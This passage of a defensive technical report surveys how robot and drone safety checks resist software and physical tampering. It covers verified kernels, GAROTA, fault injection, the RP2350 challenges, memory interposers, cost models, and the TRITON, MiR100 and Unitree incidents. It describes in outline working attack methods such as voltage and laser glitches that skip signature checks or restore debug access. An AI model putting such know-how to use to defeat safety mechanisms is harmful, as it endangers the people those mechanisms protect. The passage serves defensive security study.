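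Few tamper-resistant designs have faced attackers with this much inside knowledge on a real aircraft. But DARPA goes too far in writing that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in their partition. The kernel's developers report that the complete set of proofs applied to an Arm processor, while the helicopter's mission computer had an Intel one. The flight computer also kept a commercial operating system and its old code for the innermost control loop. The containment was an impressive test result supported by related proofs. As James P. Anderson warned about tiger teams, a failed break-in doesn't prove that a system has no flaws.

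### seL4 since the trials

DARPA later applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2021, DARPA invited participants to steal a drone protected by seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded. The carmaker NIO has used the kernel in production electric cars since 2024. Collins Aerospace (2025) integrated seL4 with software for groups of drones and ran an autonomous surveillance mission in a simulation that included the real computing hardware.

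seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* also reports that Proofcraft completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors in 2026. But seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) lists two critical flaws. One affected an unverified configuration for Intel-type processors and let a malicious virtual machine run code inside the kernel with help from the program that manages it. The other could crash the kernel on older Arm chips, even in verified configurations, because the proofs had assumed that certain cache operations were safe. The standard frameworks for building seL4 systems do not give components the capabilities needed to cause that crash.

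The next release, 17.0.0, fixed more problems, several of which Anthropic had reported. These problems were also in unverified configurations or in code that the proofs do not cover. None of these flaws contradicts a theorem, but a designer who relies on the proofs has to check their assumptions against the exact chip and configuration in the product.

### An intact check that never runs

During the HACMS programme, a research quadcopter failed without being attacked. Rockwell Collins traced the failure to a communication driver that did not properly clear its interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause its current task to handle something urgent. The interrupt kept recurring and delayed other tasks until the quadcopter failed. The fault appeared only under full load, and the engineers fixed it two weeks before a demonstration.

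Nobody had altered the software, so its integrity was intact, but it did not run when needed, which is a failure of availability. Memory protection does not stop an intruder from causing the same failure with a denial-of-service attack, for example by flooding the radio with messages.

Giving the safety check the highest priority is not always practical. In Heiser's example, a critical control loop needs 20 milliseconds of processor time in every 100, but the network driver might lose packets if it could not interrupt the loop. seL4 can let the driver interrupt the loop but limit the driver to, say, 2 microseconds in every 10. Even a driver controlled by an intruder then takes at most 20 of the 100 milliseconds, which leaves 80 for the loop. In 2026 Proofcraft proved that the version of the kernel with these time budgets meets its specification on RISC-V, and it is extending the proof to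 Arm.

### GAROTA: a routine that malware cannot postpone

seL4 relies on address-translation hardware that the cheapest microcontrollers lack. Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik (2021), in *GAROTA*, designed a small circuit for chips of that class, which have a few kilobytes of memory and often no operating system. Other roots of trust for such chips can give an outside party evidence of what a device has done (attestation, a later subject), but malware can simply discard the request for it. GAROTA makes a trusted routine run whenever a chosen event, called a trigger, occurs, even if an intruder controls all the other software.

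The prototype supports three types of trigger:

- A signal on an input pin. In the example, a temperature circuit raises a voltage above a threshold and the routine sounds an alarm. Resistors set the threshold, so no program can change it.
- A timer, which runs the routine at regular intervals.
- A network message. The routine examines each message before other software does and can obey an order to reset the chip. (The example leaves out authentication, which a real device would need.)

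Earlier designs, Cider and Lazarus, worked only with timers and needed a second microcontroller or TrustZone.

All three triggers use ordinary interrupts, which malware could normally switch off or redirect. GAROTA's circuit runs alongside the processor and monitors which instruction is running and which addresses the processor and the DMA controller are using. It resets the chip immediately if

- untrusted software or the DMA controller tries to write to program memory, which contains the routine, the boot code and the table that assigns a handler to each interrupt;
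- either of them tries to change the trigger's settings;
- untrusted software switches off interrupts;
- the processor enters the routine anywhere except at its first instruction, or leaves it anywhere except at its last;
- an interrupt or a DMA transfer occurs while the routine is running.

After a reset, the boot code runs, and then the trusted routine runs with interrupts and DMA still off. Malware that interferes with the routine therefore only makes it start again.

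The verification had two stages. A model checker, a program that examines every possible state of a design, took 3.1 seconds to confirm that the circuit obeys seven logical properties. A computer-checked proof then derived two guarantees from such properties: a trigger always leads to the start of the routine, and the routine either finishes without interruption or starts over. The proof assumes that the processor follows its specification and does not cover mistakes in the routine itself.

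Aliaj and colleagues added the circuit to an open-source version of a common microcontroller, the MSP430. It required 42 more logic elements (2.3%) and 33 more registers (4.8%), reserved 2 kilobytes of program memory and caused no noticeable slowdown. The larger obstacle for a manufacturer is that the circuit must be built into the chip, so it cannot protect devices already in use.

A robot designer would have to close three gaps. First, the proof shows that the routine will run eventually, but not by a deadline. If a reset took 50 milliseconds, a rover moving at 2 m/s would travel 10 centimetres during it. Second, the circuit protects data memory only while the routine is running, so the speed limit has to be in program memory. Third, malware can still write to the motor's registers between runs. If the routine takes one millisecond in every ten and lowers the speed each time, malware can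 raise it again for the other nine. Instead of lowering the speed, the routine could trip a hardware switch that keeps the motor off until a person resets the switch.

### Software that checks itself

Some devices have none of this hardware, and their manufacturers can change only the software.

Control-flow integrity protects the order in which instructions run. When a function finishes, the processor typically looks in data memory for the address of the next instruction. A malformed radio message might overwrite that address so that the processor continues just after the speed comparison. The robot then skips its check, even though every instruction it runs is genuine. To prevent this, a compiler works out in advance where each jump and return may go and adds instructions that test the destination first. The method doesn't detect altered data, so it would miss an attacker changing the limit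 from 1.5 to 15 metres per second. It also needs read-only code, since an intruder who can rewrite the program can remove the added tests. The hypervisor that Nesti and colleagues used includes control-flow integrity, but they report no results for it.

In self-checksumming, a program adds up its own instructions as if they were numbers and compares the total with an expected value. An intruder can delete the comparison, so designers use several checkers that also check one another. Someone who controls the operating system can still evade them by giving the checkers a clean copy of the code to read while the processor runs an altered one. In 2005 researchers proposed detecting this with code that rewrites itself. If the program reads and writes one copy but runs another, its changes never reach the running copy and the total comes out wrong.

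In *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code*, Morse and Kozsik (2026) add a time limit. As their checksum routine runs, it changes one of its own instructions depending on the result so far, for example from addition to subtraction. To make altered code produce the right total, an intruder has to imitate all these changes. That takes longer, so the program treats slowness as evidence of tampering.

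On a PC with an Intel Core i7, the best version checked 32.5 kilobytes of code in 0.18 milliseconds on average, while a faithful imitation without self-modifying code took 16.3 milliseconds. This advantage comes from careful tuning to the processor. The basic handwritten version was about eight times slower than its imitation, so a time limit would not have caught the imitator.

The scheme rests on these assumptions:

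- The processor runs the same copy of the code that the checker reads.
- Every protected byte is covered by a checker, the checkers cover one another, and at least one of them stays unmodified.
- The genuine check meets the time limit, and no imitation can.
- No other device, such as a DMA controller, writes to the protected memory.
- The clock is accurate.
- An alteration stays in place until the scheduled checks that cover it have run.
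- Each checker has its own code for raising the alarm, and this code is also protected.
- Every alteration changes the checker's result. The checksum is not a cryptographic hash, so two alterations can cancel each other out.

Morse and Kozsik used the proof checker Lean to prove that an alarm eventually occurs if all these assumptions hold and the processor runs altered code. They also proved that each assumption is necessary. If the program reads the processor's own time counter, an intruder with ordinary user rights cannot falsify the clock, but one who controls the operating system still can.

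The proof doesn't guarantee that the alarm comes first, because the checks run at intervals. Suppose a check runs every 100 milliseconds and an intruder alters the speed limit's code just after one. At 2 m/s, the rover can travel 0.2 metres before the next check finds a wrong total. If the only evidence is slowness, and the program waits for three slow checks in a row to avoid false alarms, the rover can travel 0.6 metres before the alarm. An intruder who restores the original code before the next check may never trigger an alarm.

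The scheme is also a poor match for small robots. It relies on the complicated timing of PC processors, and a simple microcontroller's timing is much easier to predict and imitate. The code has to stay writable, so it can't have the read-only protection of an MPU. On a chip with GAROTA, the first self-modification outside the trusted routine would cause a reset.

### Choosing between the options

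None of these methods defends against someone with physical access. Aliaj and colleagues exclude physical attacks, and Heiser writes that seL4's guarantees no longer hold if someone makes the hardware misbehave. The table therefore covers only attacks through software.

| Option | Attacker resisted | Added cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPU or PMP | Intruder in unprivileged software | Little hardware, but developers must separate the programs | Privileged code can stop the check, and DMA may bypass the circuit |
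| TrustZone | Intruder with full control of the non-secure world | A chip that supports it, and work to move the check | A flaw in any secure-world software |
| Hypervisor | Intruder with full control of another operating system on the chip | A larger processor and one or two of its cores | Flaws in the hypervisor or its configuration |
| seL4 | As for a hypervisor, with proofs of isolation | A processor with address translation, and rare expertise | Drivers, unproved configurations and false assumptions |
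| GAROTA | Intruder in all software except the trusted routine | 2.3% more logic, 4.8% more registers and a new chip | No deadline, and exposed data and motor controls between runs |
| Control-flow integrity | Intruder who can corrupt data but not code | Extra instructions at jumps and returns | Altered limits and settings |
| Self-modifying checksums | Intruder with ordinary user rights | Processor time, tuning and writable code | Late alarms, and a clock that the operating system can falsify |

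The best choice depends partly on whether the device is safe when it stops. On a delivery robot, the boot code could lock the check's memory with PMP, and the motor drives could again depend on a steady signal that only the check can send. An intruder who starved the check of processor time would then only stop the robot. A drone cannot safely stop in flight, so its designers have to guarantee processor time for the check as well as protect its memory.

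## Resisting attackers with physical access

Customers keep delivery robots in their garages, operators leave them on pavements overnight, and armies capture each other's drones. Designers therefore have to assume that an attacker has the device, can spend months on it, and can buy a second one to practise on. The attacker can also make the chip execute instructions incorrectly, which memory protection and verified kernels assume will not happen.

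Some proposals depend heavily on hardware resisting tampering. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes secure hardware that checks each action of a drone or robot against a formal specification before the device carries it out, which is meant to make violations "provably physically impossible". But a proof can only describe a model of the hardware, and many physical attacks work by making the real hardware behave differently from the model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses related mechanisms for data-centre chips and identifies robust tamper protection as an open challenge, since the attackers may include states.

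Attacks that destroy a chip are useless to an owner who wants to raise his robot's speed limit, because the robot has to keep working afterward. But they can be very useful to someone trying to steal a key that opens other robots, since he can ruin as many robots as he can afford.

### Enclosures, meshes and key erasure

A seal shows an inspector that someone has opened the case. A case switch, a small button that the closed lid holds down, detects the opening as it happens, but an attacker who knows where the switch is can drill in from another side. Some manufacturers therefore wrap the circuit board in a conductive mesh, a sheet carrying a long, fine, winding wire, and embed both in hard resin. A monitoring circuit detects the change in the wire's resistance if a drill cuts it or a blade presses two stretches of it together, but a tool thinner than the gaps in the mesh can still get through.

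Environmental sensors can detect attacks that leave the wrapping intact. For example, memory that needs power to keep its contents loses them more slowly when cold, so an attacker may freeze a device before cutting its power. A temperature sensor can detect the cooling early enough for the device to respond. Other sensors react to light inside a closed case or to a supply voltage outside the normal range.

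The usual response to tampering is zeroisation, the erasure of secret keys. Designers encrypt all the sensitive data under one short key, so the device only has to erase a few dozen bytes. The monitoring circuit must work while the device is switched off, so it needs a battery. A failing battery must also trigger erasure, because otherwise an attacker could wait for it to run down.

Unlike the secrets in a bank's security module, a robot's speed limit does not need to be hidden, so erasing a key protects pedestrians only if the robot cannot move without it. Designers can arrange this by putting the speed check and a key inside the mesh and giving the motor drives a copy of the key. The drives then obey only commands that carry a valid authentication code, a short value that nobody can compute without the key. Breaking the mesh erases the key inside it, and the drives then ignore every command.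 The drives also need protection because they hold a copy of the key.

Chipmakers supply some of the parts for tamper protection. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024) describes a ready-made circuit that monitors a chip's debug port and can erase a key in battery-backed memory, but the equipment manufacturer must connect it to the rest of the system and provide the coating and enclosure. According to Feng and colleagues, the robot industry focuses on precise algorithms and low costs and often adds security as an afterthought. A mesh is hard to add late in the design because it affects the shape of the board, the cooling and the repair procedure.

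### Secure elements and unclonable functions

A secure element is a small separate chip, similar to the one in a bank card, that stores keys and uses them without releasing them. It makes key theft harder but does not check whether the commands it authenticates are safe. If a delivery robot's main controller can use the secure element to authenticate any speed command, an intruder who controls the main controller can get unsafe commands authenticated without stealing the key. To prevent this, the secure element must accept requests only from the robot's safety check, or run the check itself.

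A physically unclonable function (PUF) lets a chip derive its key from small physical differences between chips of the same design, instead of storing the key. In one common type, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, depending on tiny differences between its transistors. The resulting pattern differs from chip to chip but is nearly the same each time a given chip starts. Because some cells can change between starts, the chip needs stored correction data to recover the same key every time. If 5% of the cells change, for example, a 256-bit pattern contains about 13 errors.

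A physical unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from manufacturing differences in a chip, so an attacker who opens the chip while it is switched off finds no key to read. Once the chip is running, the key exists in its circuits like any other key, and open debug access may expose it. "Unclonable" describes the manufacturing differences, not the key, so anyone who learns the key can copy it. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fault injection, includes published attacks that broke PUFs by disturbing the chip.

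### How a disturbance can skip a check

In fault injection, an attacker physically disturbs a chip to cause an error the attacker can use. Between two ticks of the chip's clock, signals must travel through its logic circuits and settle before storage cells capture the result. A brief drop in the supply voltage slows the signals, so a cell may capture the wrong value. An early or extra clock tick can cause the same error. The processor may then skip an instruction, perhaps the one that compares a signature with the expected value. An electromagnetic pulse can cause such errors in one small area of the chip, and a laser can flip individual bits.

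| Technique | Estimated cost of tools | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock disturbance | $50 to $600 | 1.4% |
| Electromagnetic pulse | $4,000 to over $10,000 | About 2% |
| Laser | $500 to over $50,000 | About 100% |

Liu and colleagues estimated the figures from retail prices and separate experiments, so the success rates are not strictly comparable. The survey also mentions precisely timed clock disturbances that worked every time on well-studied chips. Its examples from outside the laboratory include a smart meter, a satellite terminal, car control units and a modification for a games console.

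A single fault does little to a check that runs continuously. If the delivery robot compares its speed with the limit 100 times a second, skipping one comparison leaves it unsupervised for an extra hundredth of a second, in which it travels 2 centimetres at 2 m/s. Faults are much more dangerous when they change a decision with a lasting effect, such as whether the boot code accepts a firmware signature or whether a debug port stays locked. Altered firmware that is wrongly accepted can run for weeks.

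Designers can make the chip repeat an important comparison. If a fault succeeds once in 71 attempts, which is the 1.4% in the table, two independent faults succeed together about once in 5,100. They can also insert a random delay before the comparison, so that the attacker does not know when to strike. With 100 equally likely delays, he needs 100 times as many attempts. At one attempt a second, the average time to succeed would be

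- about a minute with no countermeasure,
- 85 minutes with two comparisons,
- two hours with one comparison and a random delay,
- 19 months with two comparisons and a separate random delay before each.

The last figure holds only if the two faults are independent and the delays are unpredictable. One long disturbance might corrupt both comparisons, and an attacker who can detect from outside when each delay ends again needs only 85 minutes. Many chips therefore also have voltage and clock detectors, which halt the processor when they sense a disturbance, and fuses that permanently disable the debug ports.

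### The RP2350 challenge

Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports an unusually open test of all these countermeasures. In August 2024, the company, a British maker of small computers, launched the RP2350, a microcontroller with secure boot, TrustZone, detectors for voltage disturbances, and a coprocessor that provides redundant checks and random delays. The company offered $10,000 to the first person who could read a secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory, where each bit can change only once. Nobody succeeded within the one-month deadline, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It then received four valid entries, all of which needed physical access, and paid $20,000 for each.

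Aedan Cullen defeated a chip's safeguard against power faults. The chip reads a known value close to its security settings, so that a disturbance shows up as a mismatch. Cullen found that the memory could keep returning the known value after losing power, and that the chip would then load this value as its settings, which happened to switch debugging on.

Marius Muench used a voltage disturbance to make the processor skip an instruction in the reboot code, which then started unsigned software. The designers had hardened the code that accepted reboot commands, but not the function it called, which assumed its inputs were already safe. Muench found this attack after several months and many dead ends.

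Kévin Courdesses avoided the voltage detectors with a laser he built on a limited budget. One pulse made the chip hash genuine firmware and then run different firmware. Caliptra had a similar gap between checking and loading because of a coding mistake, whereas Courdesses used the laser to create one in code that would otherwise have worked.

The security company IOActive read the memory cells directly with an ion beam. Its method recovered only the combined value of each pair of neighbouring cells. The suggested remedy is therefore to store each bit beside its opposite, so that all pairs look the same.

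Raspberry Pi had also commissioned a separate evaluation from the security firm Hextree. At their most sensitive setting, the detectors caught many voltage disturbances but missed enough for an attack to remain feasible, and localised electromagnetic pulses did not trigger them. Hextree could observe the random delays from outside and could fairly reliably cause two well-timed faults in one run. Both assumptions behind the 19-month figure are therefore doubtful on a real chip. Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated its detectors, the difficulty of injecting several faults, and the cost of laser attacks. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacks in full and proposes countermeasures.

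The company corrected several of the flaws in a revised chip. Ledger Donjon, the research laboratory of a company that makes cryptocurrency hardware wallets, tested that chip in September 2026 and described the attack in *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026). Its researchers enabled secure boot, set the detectors to maximum sensitivity and permanently disabled debugging. With laser pulses at two points on the chip, they restored debug access and read the secret. The fuse that disabled debugging could be overridden by a register that let trusted software switch debugging back on, and the laser changed that register without any software.

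This attack required destructive preparation, and the well-equipped laboratory that carried it out used about $250,000 of equipment. Someone may find a cheaper way to attack the revision, as Courdesses did with lasers.

These results apply directly to robots, since the RP2350 is the kind of chip that would run a robot's safety check. They matter most for key theft. An owner who used a voltage fault to run unsigned firmware would have to repeat the fault at every start, although a small add-on board inside the case could do this automatically.

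### Secrets that leak through the power supply

A side channel is a physical effect of a computation, such as its timing, heat or power use, that reveals information about the data. A processor draws slightly different amounts of current depending on how many bits it changes. An attacker can record the current while a chip encrypts many known messages, guess one byte of the key, and calculate how the current would have varied if the guess were right. Only the correct guess fits the recordings well. A 128-bit key has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, but an attacker who can test its 16 bytes one at a time needs at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses.

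Designers use secret sharing to counter attackers who record the current a chip draws. To process a secret bit *x*, the chip picks a random bit *r* and works on two shares, *r* and *x* ⊕ *r*, where ⊕ gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Each share is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever *x* is, so an attacker who measures the current drawn in processing only one share learns nothing about *x*. The chip can also carry out its operations in random order, which makes recordings hard to compare.

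The RP2350 uses both methods when it decrypts firmware. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) explains that the company offered another $20,000 in July 2025 for a successful side-channel attack. After almost six months nobody had won, so the company switched off the random ordering to make the task easier and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. In its own analysis, it could distinguish a key of all zeros from a key of all ones but could not narrow down an ordinary key. This is encouraging evidence for secret sharing, though one reader commented that the prize was too low for people with the necessary skills. The first challenge's prize also went unclaimed at its original deadline.

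How much a leaked key weakens a safety check depends on what the key does. An attacker with the decryption key can read the firmware and look for flaws in it, but needs the manufacturer's private key to sign a new version.

### A drone's fail-safe routine

In *Glitch in the Sky*, Hsiao, Li and colleagues (2026) aimed voltage faults at a safety mechanism in PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot for drones. If a drone loses its radio link or its battery runs critically low, PX4 normally sends it back to its launch point. If the battery reaches an emergency level, the drone lands at once.

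The researchers first simulated faults in the compiled code. In the emergency scenario, 1,363 of 26,976 faults (5%) led to exploitable results. They then disturbed the power supply of a development board with a processor from a family common in flight controllers. The timing of the successful faults roughly matched the simulation, and the most common result was that the routine chose no action. PX4 represents "no action" as 0, the same value a register holds after a fault clears it, which may have made the attack easier. A designer could instead use values that differ in many bits, as Caliptra does for success and failure.

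Finally, they tested the consequences in a flight simulator by manually setting the chosen action to "none". The simulated drone hovered instead of returning when it lost its radio link and when its battery was critically low. It still landed in the battery emergency, apparently because another part of PX4 gave landing a higher priority.

Hsiao and colleagues conclude that a voltage-fault attack on a drone's fail-safe is highly practical, but their experiments only partly support this. They removed part of PX4 to make the program predictable, and they had the board signal when the fail-safe routine was about to run. They counted any deviation as a success, even when the drone would have taken the right action with an error in the accompanying data. An autopilot also repeats such checks in flight, so one fault might suppress the response only briefly. Their threat model assumes that someone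 hides a small circuit board inside the flight controller before the customer receives it, but they did not build this board. The experiments do show that a voltage fault can disrupt a fail-safe decision on an ordinary microcontroller, and that a separate landing rule can limit the damage.

### Cheap attacks on expensive servers

Trusted execution environments protect a program from the operator of the computer it runs on. In servers, they do this partly by encrypting the program's memory. In 2025, researchers attacked them with interposers, small circuit boards that sit between the processor and its memory chips.

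In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built an interposer for current server memory from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The encryption they attacked is deterministic, so equal data produces equal encrypted data. By comparing encrypted values as they passed through the interposer, the researchers recovered the keys that Intel processors use to prove that they are running protected software, and could then forge this proof for unprotected software. They also extracted a signing key from a protected AMD system.

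KU Leuven reported a different attack, Battering RAM, in which a module costing less than 50 euros manipulated memory signals to reach protected data on Intel and AMD servers without leaving a trace. Intel (2025) replied that its memory encryption does not promise protection against such attacks, and that an integrity mode on newer processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), a response to the attack by Chuang and colleagues, calls physical attacks out of scope and announces no mitigation.

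The technique does not transfer directly to a small safety chip, which keeps its working memory on the same piece of silicon and has no exposed memory bus. It is more relevant to a robot's main computer, which often has separate memory chips. Small chips have a comparable weakness if they store firmware in external flash. Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* warns that an attacker could swap the flash chip after the signature check but before the code runs. In response to the server attacks, some server users now verify that their machines are in a secure data centre, but a delivery robot cannot pass that check.

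The fall in price still matters to robot designers, because a safety case that relied on the earlier estimate would have been wrong by a factor of 170.

### How evaluators grade resistance

Two grading systems are in common use. FIPS 140-3, the US standard for equipment that handles cryptographic keys, has four levels. The physical requirements, as AMD summarises them, are cumulative:

| Level | Physical protection |
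|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | Tamper evidence and an opaque covering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, detection at covers and doors with immediate erasure of unprotected keys, and protection or testing against abnormal operating conditions |
| 4 | Detection over the whole enclosure, built-in protection against abnormal conditions, and protection against fault injection |

Software requirements also become stricter at higher levels. According to a 2019 overview by the testing company atsec, Level 2 software can use either a digital signature or a code based on a shared secret key, while Level 3 software must use a signature. Protection against fault injection is compulsory only at Level 4, so a Level 3 certificate is weak evidence that a module can resist the kind of attack that defeated the RP2350. The standard also concerns the protection of keys, so even a device with a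 Level 4 module may have other unprotected parts, such as a motor cable.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, estimates how hard an attack is. Evaluators give points for five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it, and equipment. A product is more resistant if the easiest successful attack needs more points. PSA Certified (2025), a scheme for chips in connected devices, uses the same five factors. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, publishes versions of this method for chips and for larger equipment. *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025) includes the effort of preparing a chip's package, and *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) adds the attacker's window of opportunity. The guide to security boxes is a closer match for a robot's sealed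 controller.

Under the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), evaluators score an attack twice, once for discovering it and once for repeating it, and add the scores. Slides from the industry body GlobalPlatform (2026) give the ranges. Suppose several kinds of expert need more than four months to discover an attack using public information. Discovery scores 6 points for time, 7 for expertise and none for knowledge. If a layman can repeat the attack within a day, repetition adds 3 points, for a total of 16. If repetition also takes the experts more than four months, it adds 16 points, for a total of 29. Neither total includes points for access or equipment.

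A manufacturer with a large fleet should consider the discovery and repetition scores separately. Discovery scores 13 in both cases, but where repetition scores only 3, an attacker can move on to the rest of the fleet almost at once. GlobalPlatform calls attacks that scale in this way "catastrophic" and considers remote attacks much more important than physical ones for connected devices. A physical attack that yields a shared key is both kinds, because the attacker opens one device and can then reach the others over the network.

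### What an attack costs per robot

Suppose extracting the key that authorises speed changes costs $20,000, and disabling the limiter is worth $200 to a robot's owner. If every robot has its own key and every extraction costs the same, the attacker loses $19,800 per robot. If 10,000 robots share one key, a single extraction works on all of them, at $2 per robot. The attacker could then sell access to owners at $200 each, breaking even after 100 sales and earning up to $2 million in revenue. Even Ledger Donjon's $250,000 of equipment would cost only $25 per robot across this fleet.

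Chuang and colleagues found this mistake in Secret Network, a blockchain system with a market value of $57 million. The network relied on one master key, which every participating server stored in protected memory. The researchers attacked one server, obtained the key, and could read the whole network's confidential data.

Unique keys alone may not make an attack unprofitable, because the first extraction usually costs far more than each later one. If $19,900 of the $20,000 pays for equipment and finding the method, each later extraction costs $100. Opening 10,000 robots with unique keys would then cost $1,019,900, or about $102 each, and the attack would be profitable again. To deter it, the manufacturer has to keep the cost of each later extraction above $200. A mesh helps because an attacker has to get through it on every robot, whereas keeping the design secret raises only the cost of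 finding the method.

An owner attacking the device will choose the cheapest route. If a replacement motor controller without a limit costs $150, the owner can leave the $20,000 chip alone. The designer can respond by sealing the limit, the motor drive and the motor into one unit, so that the owner has to replace all three.

### Erasure as a way to destroy robots

A device that erases its keys when someone tampers with it also gives an attacker a way to disable it. The attacker may not need to open the case if cold, vibration or radio interference can set off the sensors. False alarms disable devices too. If each robot averages one every 50 years, an operator with 10,000 robots loses about 200 a year.

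A vandal standing beside one robot gains little from triggering the erasure, since he could also smash the robot. The danger is greater when someone can trigger the erasure remotely or in many robots at once. Designers can keep the trigger off the network, so that no message can order an erasure, and limit it to signs of intrusion that require contact with the device. They can also make the damage repairable. If the check's code and limits are in read-only memory and only the keys are erased, an authorised workshop can inspect the robot and install a new unique key. This procedure needs its own protection, like any maintenance access.

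Requiring two sensors to agree before a device erases its keys reduces false alarms but makes intrusion easier. If each sensor independently detects 90% of intrusions, both will detect only 81%, and an attacker who can disable either sensor prevents the erasure. A graded response partly avoids this trade-off. One sensor's alarm could make a robot refuse new firmware and settings and drive at walking pace to a technician, while a broken mesh would erase the keys immediately. On a drone in flight, the motors must not depend on the key that the alarm erases, or the defence would cause a crash.

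## Cases in which safety mechanisms were tampered with

Most known attacks on robots' safety mechanisms have been demonstrations by researchers under controlled conditions. Outside the laboratory, the best-documented attack on a safety controller took place at a refinery. Owners and operators who want a machine to work faster tamper with its safety mechanisms much more often than intruders do.

### TRITON

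In August 2017, intruders used malware to try to reprogram the safety controllers of a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia et al., 2022) calls the malware TRITON and describes it as the first publicly reported malware to target such controllers. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, calls it TRISIS.

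The controllers were Triconex models from Schneider Electric, and they had the same role as the delivery robot's speed check. Ordinary controllers ran the process. The Triconex system ran on its own hardware and could override them to halt the process when it detected a dangerous condition, such as excessive temperature or pressure.

The designers had prepared the controller thoroughly for breakdowns. Three processors run the same program and vote in every cycle, and the controller removes any processor that disagrees with the other two. If all three fail, the output circuits can put the equipment into a safe state by themselves. The voting works well against a flipped bit, but it doesn't detect an intruder who loads the same altered program into all three processors, because their votes still match.

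The intruders had been in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety controllers. According to Jeffries and colleagues, the company had not properly separated its safety network from the rest. Dragos says plants connect the safety and control networks because shared wiring is cheaper and lets operators see safety readings on their normal screens. But anyone who gets into the control network can then reach the service that reprograms the safety controller. A plant can instead install a firewall that lets readings out but blocks incoming commands. Engineers then have to walk to a particular workstation to change the safety program, but they should rarely need to change it.

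A physical key switch on the controller was the last barrier. When the switch is set to "run", the controller blocks program changes. Someone had left it in "program" while the plant was operating, and Dragos judged that the "run" position would have made manipulation much less likely. Robot designers might well copy this kind of hardware protection, because an intruder on the network can't turn a key. It failed here because leaving the key in "program" had no visible disadvantage on an ordinary day. Jeffries and colleagues recommend an alarm that sounds whenever a safety system enters programming mode.

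With the switch in that position, the malware imitated Schneider Electric's own programming software and sent the controller a program. That program exploited a flaw in the firmware to gain full privileges, then altered the firmware in the controller's working memory, where a signature check at start-up would not have found the change. The intruders could then read and change the memory and run their own code remotely. Jeffries and colleagues, drawing on later government analysis, locate the flaw in firmware versions 10.0 to 10.4. Dragos wrote in 2017 that the malware used no flaw in Schneider Electric's products, but Dragos had not received all the files.

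The controllers then shut the process down because a test of their own code failed. Mandiant, a security company that responded to the incident, reported that the code in the redundant processors had failed a comparison. If so, a feature meant to catch random faults stopped a deliberate attack, perhaps only because the intruders had made a mistake. The refinery's staff did not recognise the attack at first. The safety system's support team treated the failures as technical faults, and the refinery called in security specialists only after several failures.

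Investigators have not established what the intruders wanted to achieve. According to Dragos, they might have wanted to halt the plant with false alarms, or to remove its protection and then drive the process into a dangerous state. Dragos considered a halt more likely because physical damage would require detailed knowledge of the plant and the failure of other protections, such as pressure relief valves. Jeffries and colleagues, however, class TRITON among malware designed to cause physical damage. The effort involved somewhat supports this classification, since the intruders could have stopped production without rewriting firmware. But that is an inference about motive, and the only recorded effects were the shutdowns and the lost production.

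No company has confirmed that it was the victim. In 2020, the US Treasury attributed the attack to a Russian research institute and sanctioned it. In 2022, the Justice Department unsealed charges against a programmer who worked there.

### From the refinery to a mobile robot

A refinery has fences and a permanent staff, and stopping it is safe, though expensive. Its safety program is also unique, so Dragos thought TRITON would be very hard to reuse elsewhere. Robots of the same model, by contrast, are nearly identical, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the rest. The main lesson, that a separate safety computer gives little protection if an intruder can reach and reprogram it, still applies to robots.

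The MiR100, a wheeled robot that carries loads around factories, has a weakness that closely resembles the one at the refinery. A separate safety controller stops the robot when the laser scanner detects something too close. According to GCVE (2020), a vulnerability database, the controller still had its default password, which anyone could find in a manual. An intruder could use the password to load an altered program and disable the stop. Bernhard Dieber of Joanneum Research, an Austrian institute, found the flaw, which GCVE rates 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The entry also lists several related robots as vulnerable, including models from two other manufacturers, but reports no attack that used the flaw.

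Disabling the protective stop doesn't affect navigation, so the robot would continue to steer around people and pallets. On most days nobody would notice that the stop was disabled, because a robot that navigates well rarely needs it. Suppose the robot needs the stop once a month and a technician tests it once a year. If someone disables it just after a test, the robot will face about 12 dangerous situations without protection before the next test.

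### Unitree's wireless takeovers

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a way to take over four Unitree models: the four-legged Go2 and B2, and the humanoid G1 and H1. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that the flaw was in the Bluetooth connection owners use to set up Wi-Fi. The robots encrypted the connection with built-in keys, which Makris had published that July. Anyone nearby who had the keys could run commands with full privileges. (Unitree's update packages, as an earlier section explained, also relied on a key that others could obtain.)

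An infected robot could find and infect others within Bluetooth range without human help. In their public demonstration, the researchers only made a robot restart. Makris warned that a more sophisticated attacker could install a hidden program and stop the owner from loading new firmware, which would also block the manufacturer's fix.

IEEE Spectrum describes the intruder's access as complete but does not report whether any of the four models had a safety function on separate hardware that would have continued to work. As the comparison of separate processors and hard-wired power cuts showed, an intruder can have complete access to a robot's main computer whether or not the robot has such a safety function.

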